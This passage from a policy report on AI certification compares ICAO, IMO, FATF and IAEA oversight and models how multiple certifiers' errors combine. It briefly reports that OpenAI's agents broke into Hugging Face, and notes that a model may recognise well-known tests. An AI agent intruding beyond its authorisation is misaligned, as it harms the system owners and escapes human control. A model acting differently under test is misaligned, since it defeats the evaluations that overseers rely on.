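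Approved partners could do the work for organisations that do not qualify. OpenAI already lets security firms use its restricted models for clients, who never get direct access. An international body could also vet applicants from countries that have no suitable authority, at its own expense. This would be more useful than issuing certificates to Americans, whom several organisations can already vet.

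Neither would protect users from the developer's own government. When the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying, so a hospital in Nairobi would have lost access even with a global certificate. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company later restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations after the government approved.

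### Agents acting for users

Driver licensing relies on the person who passed the test being the one who drives. A security tester with Daybreak access could start 50 AI agents and leave them unsupervised, doing work that nobody had certified them to do. *Shaping global governance of AI agents* (Signé and Yee Amezaga) argues that agents strain existing models of governance, and licensing individuals is a clear example of such a model.

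Certification rules could make certificate holders responsible for whatever their AI agents do. The rules for seafarers already require countries to penalise a shipping company that hires an uncertified person for a certified officer's job. A certificate could also limit where agents work. OpenAI allows Daybreak access through its API only for approved projects, and those using GPT-6 Cyber must connect from approved internet addresses.

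These limits would help with careless users, but they assume that the holder can control the agents. OpenAI would presumably have passed any reasonable check on users, and its agents still broke into Hugging Face in July. A certifier would have to examine how organisations contain the powerful agents they run, which is much closer to auditing a developer than to checking an identity document.

### Who could certify each group

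Users with access to dangerous capabilities are the best candidates for certification. They are few enough to vet properly, and developers can refuse to serve anyone without a certificate. Criminals can still avoid the check by using open-weight models. Independent verifiers, accredited by national governments, should gradually take over the vetting from developers. Countries could agree on a minimum standard and recognise one another's certificates, while keeping the right to suspend foreign certificates on their own territory.

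Professionals already have licensing bodies. A medical board could add questions about AI to its existing exams far more cheaply than a new authority could examine every doctor, and it can already stop dangerous doctors from practising. Because laws on hiring, credit and medicine differ between countries, national regulators and accredited private certifiers could audit the organisations that deploy AI, starting with high-risk uses.

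The general public should not need certificates. Developers can put safeguards in the models everyone uses, and regulators can test those safeguards once for each model instead of testing a billion people.

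## How existing international bodies oversee states

Proposals for an international AI body usually cite an existing body as evidence that the idea could work. Trager and colleagues modelled their plan to certify countries on the bodies that oversee how states handle aviation (ICAO), shipping (IMO) and money laundering (FATF). Others have called for an "IAEA for AI", after the agency that oversees how states handle nuclear material. These four bodies differ in what they can check and in who punishes a country that fails.

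### ICAO: a score for each country's regulator

ICAO's member states agree on safety standards, and a member that does not follow one is supposed to notify ICAO of the difference. National authorities certify and inspect airlines and aircraft, and ICAO audits those authorities.

The auditors work through a long list of questions, such as whether the country has an aviation law and whether it trains its inspectors. There were 790 questions in the edition that auditors used from 2022 to 2024, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*. The country's score, called effective implementation, is the share of applicable questions that it answers satisfactorily:

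score = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

ICAO scores a country by the percentage of applicable questions for which auditors accept its answers. A country that makes no aircraft, for example, skips the questions about aircraft design. The global average was 68.67% at the end of 2024. South Africa, one of the best performers, got a preliminary 95.12% in April 2026, according to the law firm Deneys. Every question carries the same weight, so ICAO also calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most to safety in the air.

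The averages for different parts of the audit are more informative than the total.

| Part of a country's oversight | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| Licensing and certification | 69.4% | 74.0% |
| Surveillance of licence holders | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| Resolving safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% |

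Countries are better at passing laws than at fixing the problems their inspectors find, and the gap between the two grew from about 19 points to 21 in ten years. An organisation that certified countries' AI oversight should expect the same pattern, but would have more trouble detecting it because the proposed firewall would hide the companies from its auditors.

Countries' scores can also fall between audits. Of 89 repeat audits, 50 produced a higher score, by an average of 21 points, and 39 produced a lower or unchanged one, with an average fall of 15. ICAO chooses which countries to audit partly by risk, so countries in decline may be over-represented. Still, a certificate based on an old audit would often have been wrong. ICAO carried out 36 audits in the three years to 2024, not counting narrower checks. At that pace, auditing all 193 members once would take 16 years, during which an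 AI regulator could become obsolete several times.

Fatal accidents have declined since the audits began in 1999, and ICAO attributes part of the decline to the audits. It compares the actual number of accidents with a projection based on the lowest accident rate between 1975 and 1999. But technology also improved after 1999, as ICAO acknowledges, so the comparison cannot show how much the audits contributed.

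Governments signed ICAO's founding treaty in 1944, but compulsory audits began only 55 years later, after accidents had risen in the late 1980s and 1990s. ICAO now has several hundred staff and a regular budget of a little over C$100 million a year.

### Washington and Brussels supply the penalty

ICAO can announce a "significant safety concern" about a state. According to ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*, this means that the state is not providing enough oversight, though not necessarily that any particular airline is dangerous. ICAO cannot ground an airline, and other governments decide how to respond to the announcement.

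Since 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration has put countries whose airlines serve the United States into two categories. A country is in Category 2 if its regulator falls short of the International Civil Aviation Organization's standards. Its airlines may keep their existing American routes but not add new ones, and American airlines may not sell seats on those flights under their own flight numbers. The European Union has published a list of banned airlines since 2006. It can ban a single airline or every airline that a country's regulator oversees, and it currently bans more than 100, mostly because of weak regulators.

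Thailand's case shows how these penalties combine. ICAO announced a significant safety concern there in June 2015, after finding that the regulator had certified airlines without checking them properly. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the FAA moved Thailand to Category 2 that December. The EU reviewed the same problems but did not ban any Thai airline. Thailand set up a new regulator and recertified its airlines. ICAO lifted its warning in 2017, but the FAA did not restore Category 1 until 2025.

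One international finding led to different national penalties, and countries lifted them at different times. The pressure worked because Thailand depends on foreign visitors. It would work less well on a country whose airlines fly mostly domestic routes, and no other country has comparable leverage over the United States. A good score also does not guarantee good decisions about particular aircraft, as the American approval of the Boeing 737 MAX showed.

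### IMO: flags, surveyors and ports

Members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) agree on rules for building and equipping ships and preventing pollution. The country where an owner registers a ship, called its flag state, issues the ship's safety certificates. Few flag states have surveyors in every major port, so most delegate inspections to private classification societies such as Lloyd's Register and DNV. Shipowners pay these societies and can switch between them, which creates the same conflict of interest that worries critics of private AI certifiers.

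Shipowners can also move their ships to another country's registry. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's shipping by tonnage, although most of the owners are based elsewhere. Critics call such registries flags of convenience. A registry earns fees from every ship and loses them if the owner leaves, so it has a reason to keep its rules lax. The two countries competing for AI developers in the earlier game have the same incentive.

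The *Erika*, a 24-year-old Maltese-flagged tanker, had valid certificates from the Italian classification society RINA when it broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of oil. French courts later convicted RINA, the oil company Total and others.

Port inspectors catch some of the defects that flag states and surveyors miss. After another tanker, the Liberian-registered *Amoco Cadiz*, ran aground on the same coast in 1978, European maritime authorities agreed in 1982 to coordinate their inspections. Their group, which now includes Canada, inspects about 17,000 ships a year and detains roughly one in 25 until the owner fixes the defects. It ranks flags by their detention records, and inspectors board ships from badly ranked flags more often. Delays are expensive, so a well-ranked flag attracts owners. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have earned good rankings,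 so competition between registries can reward strictness when someone other than the registry inspects the ships.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) does not inspect ships itself. It made audits of its member states compulsory only in 2016, 57 years after it first met, and it publishes the general lessons from them without naming countries. Members that do badly in an audit face no penalty. The organisation has about 300 staff and a budget of roughly £40 million a year.

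Ships can avoid strict port inspections by docking elsewhere. Some tankers carrying Russian and Iranian oil in defiance of sanctions have even sailed under the flags of fraudulent registries. An AI developer with no customers in the certified countries would be similarly hard to oversee.

### FATF: a list that moves money

The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 without a treaty. Its members agree on recommendations against money laundering and the financing of terrorism, and national authorities license and inspect banks.

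FATF checks countries through mutual evaluations. Officials from several countries read the laws of the country under review, visit it and draft a report, which the members discuss. They grade how well the laws match FATF's recommendations and, separately, how well they work. Nine regional bodies evaluate most of the countries outside FATF's own membership. Governments lend the evaluators, so FATF can operate with a secretariat of fewer than 100 people and a budget in the low tens of millions of euros.

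FATF puts a country on its "grey list" when the country has serious weaknesses but agrees to a plan for fixing them. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 countries and territories in June 2026, including Kenya, Kuwait, Monaco and Vietnam. FATF removed four in October, according to *International cooperation* (2026) by Finanssivalvonta, the Finnish financial regulator. The "black list" contains North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. FATF asks all countries to take countermeasures against North Korea and Iran, such as closing bank branches, and to apply extra checks to business with Myanmar.

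FATF's grey list officially imposes no penalty. FATF doesn't require extra checks on customers from grey-listed countries, and it asks banks not to cut off whole groups of these customers. Banks sometimes cut them off anyway, because checking customers in a risky country can cost more than their business is worth.

In an IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) tried to measure how much grey-listing reduces the flow of capital into a country. A country heading for the grey list may be losing investors for other reasons, so they assembled 2,842 variables that might matter, including interest rates, exchange rates, credit ratings and combinations of these. An ordinary regression can't reliably handle nearly that many variables, so they used a machine-learning method called double-selection lasso.

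Lasso fits a statistical model but penalizes complexity, so it drops variables that explain little. Kida and Paetzold used it once to select variables that predict capital inflows and again to select those that predict grey-listing. They then ran an ordinary regression of capital inflows on grey-listing and all the variables selected in either search. Omitting a variable that affects both inflows and grey-listing could make the list look more harmful than it is, and searching twice makes that omission less likely.

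The sample covered 81 countries from 2000 to 2017, 28 of which had been grey-listed. Capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of quarterly GDP around the time of listing, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4.6% to 10.5%. A country that produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, would therefore receive about $1.9 billion less foreign capital a quarter.

That estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Only about 0.7% of the observations came from periods of grey-listing. The baseline estimate used three quarters on each side of the announcement, and using only one reduced it to 4.8%. Inflows also recovered after the initial fall. Earlier studies had mixed results, and several found little or no effect.

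In the Inter-American Development Bank paper *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) found a smaller drop of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. For the same country, that would be $325 million to $650 million. They tried to separate the effect of the formal listing from what investors had already done during the evaluation, which may partly explain the difference. They also compared flows just before and after FATF published its decisions and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points.

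The smaller estimate is safer to rely on, and it still represents a large loss for countries on a list that officially imposes no penalties. Only 40% to 70% of the effect disappeared when a country left the list. The losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies, especially those most open to trade and foreign capital.

### Whether the laws FATF demands are working

A government that loses investment has a reason to satisfy FATF, but it may do so by passing laws it does not enforce. Lagarda and Verastegui warn that their results do not show any reduction in money laundering. They cite Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of "superficial compliance".

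FATF's own figures suggest that the problem is widespread. It reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36% in 2012. But only about half had the rules authorities need to find out who really owns a company, and only 9% were getting adequate results from them. FATF grades laws and results separately, which at least makes this gap visible, and anyone who certifies countries' AI oversight should do the same.

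A government can also refuse to comply. Iran has left most of its action plan undone since 2016, despite being on the black list.

The United States presents a different difficulty because its rules on reporting company ownership changed both before and after evaluators visited. In 2021 Congress passed a law requiring companies to report their real owners to the Treasury. The Treasury suspended this requirement for American companies in March 2025 and exempted them permanently in August 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). The evaluators made their on-site visit in March 2026 (FATF, 2026).

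Evaluators from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) concluded that the United States is falling short, according to *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* (Appel, 2026). They criticised gaps in corporate transparency and in the regulation of professionals outside finance, according to *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (PYMNTS, 2026). *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026) reports that the United States received a "Low" rating for transparency of ownership and must now go through "enhanced follow-up", which means reporting back more often.

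FATF's evaluators deserve credit for publicly criticising the United States, its most powerful member. But the prospect of a bad grade did not deter the US government, which made the exemption permanent while the evaluation was still under way. Grey-listing would also be a weak threat, because banks around the world need dollars and can hardly avoid dealing with the United States.

### IAEA: counting nuclear material

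The IAEA has the most intrusive powers of the four. Its own inspectors enter nuclear plants, including private ones, although national regulators license the plants. Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept inspections of all their nuclear material. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises don't have to, and they let inspectors into only some civilian sites. If an AI body exempted the same five countries, it would exempt the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based.

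A country first declares its nuclear material and where it keeps it. Each plant then keeps accounts, much as a warehouse does, and works out how much is missing at the end of a period:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Inspectors check the accounts by counting containers, weighing some of them and measuring their radiation. Between visits they rely on seals and cameras. They look for the loss of a "significant quantity", which is roughly enough to make a first nuclear bomb. The IAEA sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For ready-to-use plutonium, it aims to detect a loss within about a month.

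Inspectors can use a fixed quantity to calculate how much checking is enough. Suppose a store has 200 sealed cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A thief who wants 8 kg must empty four cans. If inspectors open 88 cans at random, the chance that they miss all four is about (112/200)^4, or 10%. They therefore have about a 90% chance of catching the theft by opening fewer than half the cans.

Large plants that process plutonium in liquid form are much harder to check. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kg a year and its measurements have a standard error of 1%, or 80 kg. Inspectors can catch a theft 95% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate, only if the missing amount is at least about 3.3 times the standard error, or 264 kg, which is enough for 33 bombs. They therefore have to draw up the balance more often and watch the process closely, so even nuclear accounting sometimes depends more on surveillance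 than on weighing.

International nuclear oversight is expensive. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has about 2,500 staff and a regular budget of more than €400 million a year. It spends roughly a third of that budget checking that countries do not divert nuclear material.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq and caught in North Korea

In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and confirmed that the declared material was there. Iraq was meanwhile trying to enrich uranium in secret, partly in other buildings at the same centre. Inspectors visited only what Iraq had declared, so they found no discrepancies. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also started a crash programme to build a bomb from the declared reactor fuel, planning to finish before inspectors could respond.

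The 1991 Gulf War stopped Iraq's plan to build a nuclear weapon. After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council gave inspectors access to any site, and they found and dismantled the secret weapons programme. The IAEA then developed the Additional Protocol of 1997, under which countries declare more of their nuclear activities and inspectors can visit more places at short notice. Inspectors also began swabbing surfaces for traces of uranium and plutonium. More than 140 countries have accepted the protocol, but it is voluntary.

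These better methods had an early success in North Korea. In 1992 the country declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium, about 90 grams, on one occasion. The IAEA's analysis of samples showed that it had done so several times, so it probably had more plutonium than it had declared. The agency asked to inspect two sites where it suspected that North Korea was hiding nuclear waste. North Korea refused and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty.

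The IAEA reported the violation to the Security Council, which asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. A 1994 deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme for eight years. When the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions within a week, more than 13 years after the IAEA reported the violation.

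Better nuclear inspections would have helped in Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors examined only the sites that the government declared. In North Korea, inspectors detected a violation, but governments did not stop the weapons program. A global AI authority could likewise miss violations by examining only the models that developers declare, or find a violation that no government is willing to punish.

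### Why AI capability is harder to count

Nuclear accounting can detect theft because taking 8 kg of plutonium from a store leaves 8 kg less than the records show. The same method would not detect someone copying a frontier model's parameters onto a drive, because the developer would still have everything it had before. The stolen model could also be copied any number of times, whereas a given amount of plutonium is enough for only a limited number of bombs.

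The threshold for plutonium is also more stable than one for AI computing would be. The IAEA has used 8 kg for decades, and the figure is still useful, although some experts think it is too high for a modern bomb design. A computing threshold would have to fall whenever algorithms improved.

Nuclear inspectors can identify plutonium by the radiation it emits, and can find traces of it on surfaces after it has been moved. An AI model's dangerous abilities produce no such physical evidence, and tests can miss them.

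Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to plutonium. A few companies make them, each chip can be in only one place, and training a frontier model takes many thousands. An inspector could count the chips in a data centre much as the IAEA counts cans of nuclear material. But the count would show only how much computing a developer could do, not what it had trained or how dangerous the result was. To connect the chips to the models, inspectors would need cryptographic records of the sort Harack and colleagues propose. The count also would not cover models that already exist.

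### The four bodies compared

The budgets and staff numbers below are approximate, and most cover far more than oversight of states.

| | ICAO | IMO | FATF | IAEA safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | Member states | Member states | Members, without a treaty | States, through treaties and agreements with the IAEA |
| Who certifies or licenses companies | National authorities | Flag states, often through classification societies | National authorities | National authorities |
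| Who inspects companies | National authorities | Flag states, societies and ports | National authorities | National authorities and the IAEA |
| Who checks states | ICAO auditors | IMO auditors | Officials from other countries | IAEA inspectors |
| What happens on failure | Public warning; other countries may restrict flights | Ports detain ships; no penalty for a bad audit | Listing; banks and investors pull back | Report to the Security Council |
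| Time to build | 55 years from treaty to compulsory audits | 57 years from first meeting to compulsory audits | 11 years from founding to the first public list | 40 years from founding to the Additional Protocol |
| Budget and staff | C$100 million or more; several hundred | £40 million; 300 | Low tens of millions of euros; under 100 | €400 million or more; 2,500 |
| Shared interest | Strong, since nobody wants crashes | Mixed, since some flags profit from laxity | Mixed, since some countries profit from secrecy | Strong, except in countries that want a bomb |
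| Measurable object | Partly; crashes reveal failures | Mostly; inspectors can see a rusty hull | Poor; launderers hide the money | Good for declared material |
| Outside penalty | Strong against countries that need foreign routes | Strong in strict ports | Strong against countries that need foreign capital | Depends on the Security Council |

None of the four certifies private companies worldwide. Even the IAEA, which inspects private plants, cannot license or close them. The World Health Organization comes closer, since it inspects medicine factories in many countries and approves their products for UN agencies to buy. But a manufacturer can sell without that approval wherever a national regulator allows it, so the approval is more like a purchasing standard than a licence.

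Outside penalties seem to be what gets governments to act. Thailand rebuilt its aviation regulator when its airlines lost routes, and countries on FATF's grey list pass laws to get off it. A measurable object shows whether the action worked. FATF can penalize a country without knowing whether money laundering there has fallen. The IAEA had good measurements in North Korea but no effective penalty, and the country built a bomb. Aviation oversight, where countries also share a strong interest in safety, is arguably the most successful. Four bodies are too few to prove which condition matters most, and each had other advantages.

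AI developers need chips and customers, so losing access to them could serve as an outside penalty. Measurement is a much weaker point, and governments share an interest in avoiding catastrophe but not in slowing down their own companies. AI is therefore more like money laundering than aviation. FATF, the money-laundering body, is the model governments could copy soonest, because it needed no treaty and published its first list of uncooperative countries in 2000, only 11 years after its founding. However, of these models, it has the least evidence of reducing the harm it was set up to prevent.

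## One certifier, or many that recognise one another

Few internationally traded products have a single global certifier. More often, certifiers in many countries accept one another's results, for example with kettles. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of trade, environmental and arms treaties to ask whether AI governance needs one central institution or whether several would be enough. They weigh six considerations, which apply to international bodies in general and not only to certifiers.

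### Lessons from older treaties

A central body can have more political power than many separate ones. The WTO is so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Environmental treaties have no such central body and sometimes work against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged companies to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Governments did not agree to phase these down until 2016. Two AI certifiers could conflict in a similar way if one required developers to keep detailed logs for safety and the other required them to delete the logs for privacy.

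A central body is also cheaper to run and easier to take part in. Hundreds of overlapping environmental agreements each have their own meetings and reports, which poorer countries and campaign groups struggle to keep up with. Separate AI bodies would have to compete for the same few experts.

One argument against centralisation is that central bodies can be slow and brittle. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In the trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to a 38% cut. Once a central body exists, lobbyists can concentrate on it. Critics accused the World Health Organization of giving companies undue influence over its response to the 2009 flu pandemic. Cihon and colleagues add that several smaller bodies may be no safer from lobbying, because powerful companies can afford to send people to all of them. But if a central body fails,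 everything it covers fails at once, and if it survives without achieving much, it can block better attempts.

A central body also has to choose between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement limited its legal obligations so that the American president could join without Senate approval, and the United States has since left twice.

The last two considerations, forum shopping and coordination, could favour either side. Forum shopping means taking an issue to the institution most likely to give the desired result. Rich countries moved intellectual property from a UN trade body to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over the objections of poorer countries. But campaigners against landmines also left a stalled forum, and they got a treaty banning the mines. On coordination, a single body avoids conflicting mandates, while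 separate bodies can try different approaches and sometimes coordinate on their own. Trade agreements eventually merged into the WTO, though it took decades.

Cihon and colleagues conclude that the design of a central body matters more than centralisation, and that a badly designed one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They recommend watching whether existing bodies coordinate before building a new one. Their examples illustrate the risks well but don't establish how common each risk is. Most of the examples concern negotiating rules, whereas a certifier must judge applicants one by one and will sometimes be wrong.

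### Five certifiers and a 5% error rate

Suppose a single certifier wrongly passes 5% of unsafe systems. If there are instead five certifiers with the same error rate, their mistakes are independent, and a developer needs only one certificate and can try each certifier in turn, an unsafe system has a 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%, chance of being certified. If the developer needs all five certificates, the chance is 0.05^5, or about 3 in 10 million.

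Under mutual recognition, a system normally needs only one certificate. A network of certifiers, each as good as the global authority, could therefore pass more than four times as many unsafe systems as that authority would. Separate national licences would not solve this for open-weight models, which people can download from any country.

The effect on safe systems is the reverse. If each certifier wrongly refuses 5% of them, a developer that needs only one certificate will almost always get one, but a developer that needs all five has a 23% chance of being wrongly refused. Requiring three certificates out of five would reduce both kinds of error to about 0.12%.

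These results depend heavily on certifiers making independent errors, which they don't if they use the same methods. Suppose 4% of unsafe systems have a flaw that the standard test cannot detect, so all five certifiers pass them. Each certifier also misses about 1% of the rest through its own mistakes, which keeps its total error rate at 5%. Requiring all five certificates then lets through about 4% of unsafe systems, more than 100,000 times the earlier figure.

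| Rule | Unsafe systems passed, independent mistakes | Unsafe systems passed, shared blind spot | Safe systems refused, independent mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One certifier | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Any one of five | 23% | 9% | 3 in 10 million |
| At least three of five | 0.12% | 4% | 0.12% |
| All five | 3 in 10 million | 4% | 23% |

AI certifiers would probably miss many of the same problems. A model that recognises a well-known test in one laboratory will probably recognise it in others. Extra certifiers would catch careless mistakes, but they would catch unknown dangers only if they examined models in different ways.

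### What existing networks accept from one another

Government agencies in about 30 countries use a standard called the Common Criteria to evaluate security products such as firewalls. Approved laboratories test the product, and a national body issues a certificate that the other countries accept. They used to accept certificates up to the fourth of seven levels of scrutiny. But laboratories could use different tests for the same level, and American officials doubted that the results were comparable.

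In 2014 the members narrowed the arrangement. They now accept one another's certificates only at the two lowest levels, unless the laboratory followed detailed requirements that members wrote together for that type of product. A smaller group of European countries trusted one another more and went on accepting more demanding evaluations, particularly of smart cards.

Two agreements under the UN Economic Commission for Europe cover cars. Under the 1958 agreement, when one country approves a type of headlamp or brake under a shared regulation, the manufacturer can sell it in every other country that applies the regulation. The United States never joined because it doesn't approve cars before sale. Manufacturers there must by law certify their own cars, and the government buys some to test and can order recalls. The 1998 agreement lets the United States help write global technical rules without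 accepting other countries' approvals. Countries that disagree about licensing AI could similarly agree on how to test it.

Regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States share audits through the Medical Device Single Audit Program. They approve private auditors, who inspect a manufacturer's quality system once for all five countries. The auditors grade problems on a common scale and must warn the regulators within five working days if they find serious ones. Each regulator then decides for itself what the manufacturer may sell. Similar sharing would spare the Toronto developer many repeated audits, but medical manufacturers still choose and pay their auditor.

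Accreditors have gone furthest towards a single body. On 1 January 2026 their two international networks, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), merged into Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, a non-profit registered in New Zealand. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) calls it the single international authority on accrediting laboratories, certifiers and inspectors (*Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*).

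Accreditors in the new body evaluate one another against a common standard, with support from six regional groups, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026). Members then recognise results from the laboratories and certifiers that other members have accredited. The body itself does not inspect factories or certify products. The merger replaced two recognition arrangements with one and left the certifiers as separate, competing organisations.

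### Breast implants with the wrong gel

In the European Union, a manufacturer of medical devices can choose which notified body certifies it, and the certificate lets it sell throughout the EU. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which first approved its quality system in 1997. From October 2002, PIP filled breast implants with a different silicone gel from the one in its application. TÜV Rheinland renewed its approval in 2004 and 2007, and French health inspectors discovered the fraud only in March 2010. More than 300,000 women received implants that PIP made in the decade before the discovery, according to *French court orders damages for victims of PIP breast implant scandal* (Protard and Lough, 2021).

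The evidence was in PIP's own accounts. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), noted that PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants that year. PIP deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its records but did not falsify the figures for the approved gel. Its staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew auditors were coming, so a surprise visit would have exposed them.

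The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) found that a notified body such as TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to make surprise visits or to examine devices or business records, unless it had evidence that something was wrong. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) argues that the company's job was to verify procedures, not to test implants, and that the criminal courts found it to be a victim of PIP's fraud. That is a fair description of a process certificate, but the French court held that the missing purchases were the kind of evidence that required a surprise visit.

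The victims' compensation also took years to resolve. In 2021 an appeal court admitted claims from 13,456 women (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021) and ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay them €3,000 each (DW, *PIP breast implants*, 2021). The Cour de cassation upheld the finding of negligence but sent the question of damages to another court, because the judges had held TÜV Rheinland responsible from April 2001, before the fraud began.

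Mutual recognition spread the effects of TÜV Rheinland's mistake across Europe, but a single European certifier that announced its visits could have made the same mistake. The EU kept its many notified bodies and, in rules adopted in 2017, required them to carry out at least one surprise audit every five years.

A shared record of refusals might also have helped. TÜV Rheinland told the court that in May 2000 American officials had refused to approve PIP's silicone implants, and that nobody had informed the company. The refusal came before the fraud, so it could not have revealed the wrong gel, but it would have been a reason to watch PIP more closely.

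### The 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, after leaving much of the checking to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. Regulators elsewhere relied largely on the FAA's work. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system that relied on faulty readings from a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down.

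Many countries approved the aircraft, but it had only one thorough review. In the table's terms, its regulators were closer to one certifier than to five that all had to agree.

Other regulators stopped deferring to the FAA after the second Boeing 737 MAX crash. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the EU the day after that, while the FAA still considered it safe. The FAA grounded it on 13 March 2019 and cleared it to fly again in November 2020. Canada and the EU finished their own reviews two months later and added conditions, such as letting pilots silence a distracting false alarm. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023. The extra reviews gave passengers better protection, but they delayed airlines and cost Boeing a great deal of money. If regulators had trusted one another less in 2017, they might have found the fault when it was much cheaper to fix.

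### Auditors that factories cannot choose

TÜV Rheinland worked for PIP, and many of the people checking the 737 MAX worked for Boeing. Developers that choose their own certifier can also look for the one most likely to pass them, which is called certificate shopping. If four certifiers wrongly pass 5% of unsafe systems and a fifth passes 20%, a developer that knows this will go to the fifth. Random assignment would reduce an unsafe system's average chance of passing from 20% to 8%.

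Researchers have tested randomly assigning auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential must hire a private auditor every year. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an audit market with strict formal rules. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

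The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund instead of a fee from the plant.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
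- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

The engineers also checked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported 7% of soot and dust readings at these plants as over the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% were. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit under the old system and about 5% under the new one. The audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better firms.

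The plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about 0.11 if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Gujarat's regulator saves its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for the worst offenders, so the dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an honest report.

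Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say for certain how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat checks, for example, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still take a bribe. They tentatively estimate a cost of $1,300 and a benefit of $7,300 per plant, and warn that the results could fade if the engineers began colluding with the auditors.

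This is better evidence than the studies of ISO certificates because plants were randomly assigned to the new system. The engineers could measure the same chimney with the same equipment, but two evaluators of an AI model may get different results because one is better at drawing out its abilities. Repeat checks would work best for fixed tests and for factual questions, such as whether a developer ran the evaluations it reported. An AI auditor may also need months to learn how a company works, so each assignment would have to last longer than a year.

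### A shared accreditor with more power

A shared accreditor could give most of the benefit of a single certifier, but not if it only checked qualifications. Germany had designated TÜV Rheinland, and Gujarat's regulator had certified every auditor that filed false reports. An accreditor for AI would also need to control who audits whom and who pays.

Like the proposed American clearinghouse, the accreditor could collect fees from developers and assign their certifiers. It could assign them by public lottery and have a second certifier repeat a fifth of the audits. If 30 developers each had a $1 million audit every year, the repeats would add about $6 million a year. The accreditor would also report every refusal to all the other certifiers, and a refusal would apply everywhere unless an appeal panel overturned it. An unsafe system would then have about a 5% chance of passing, the same as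 with a single authority, plus the chance that the appeal panel mistakenly overturned a refusal.

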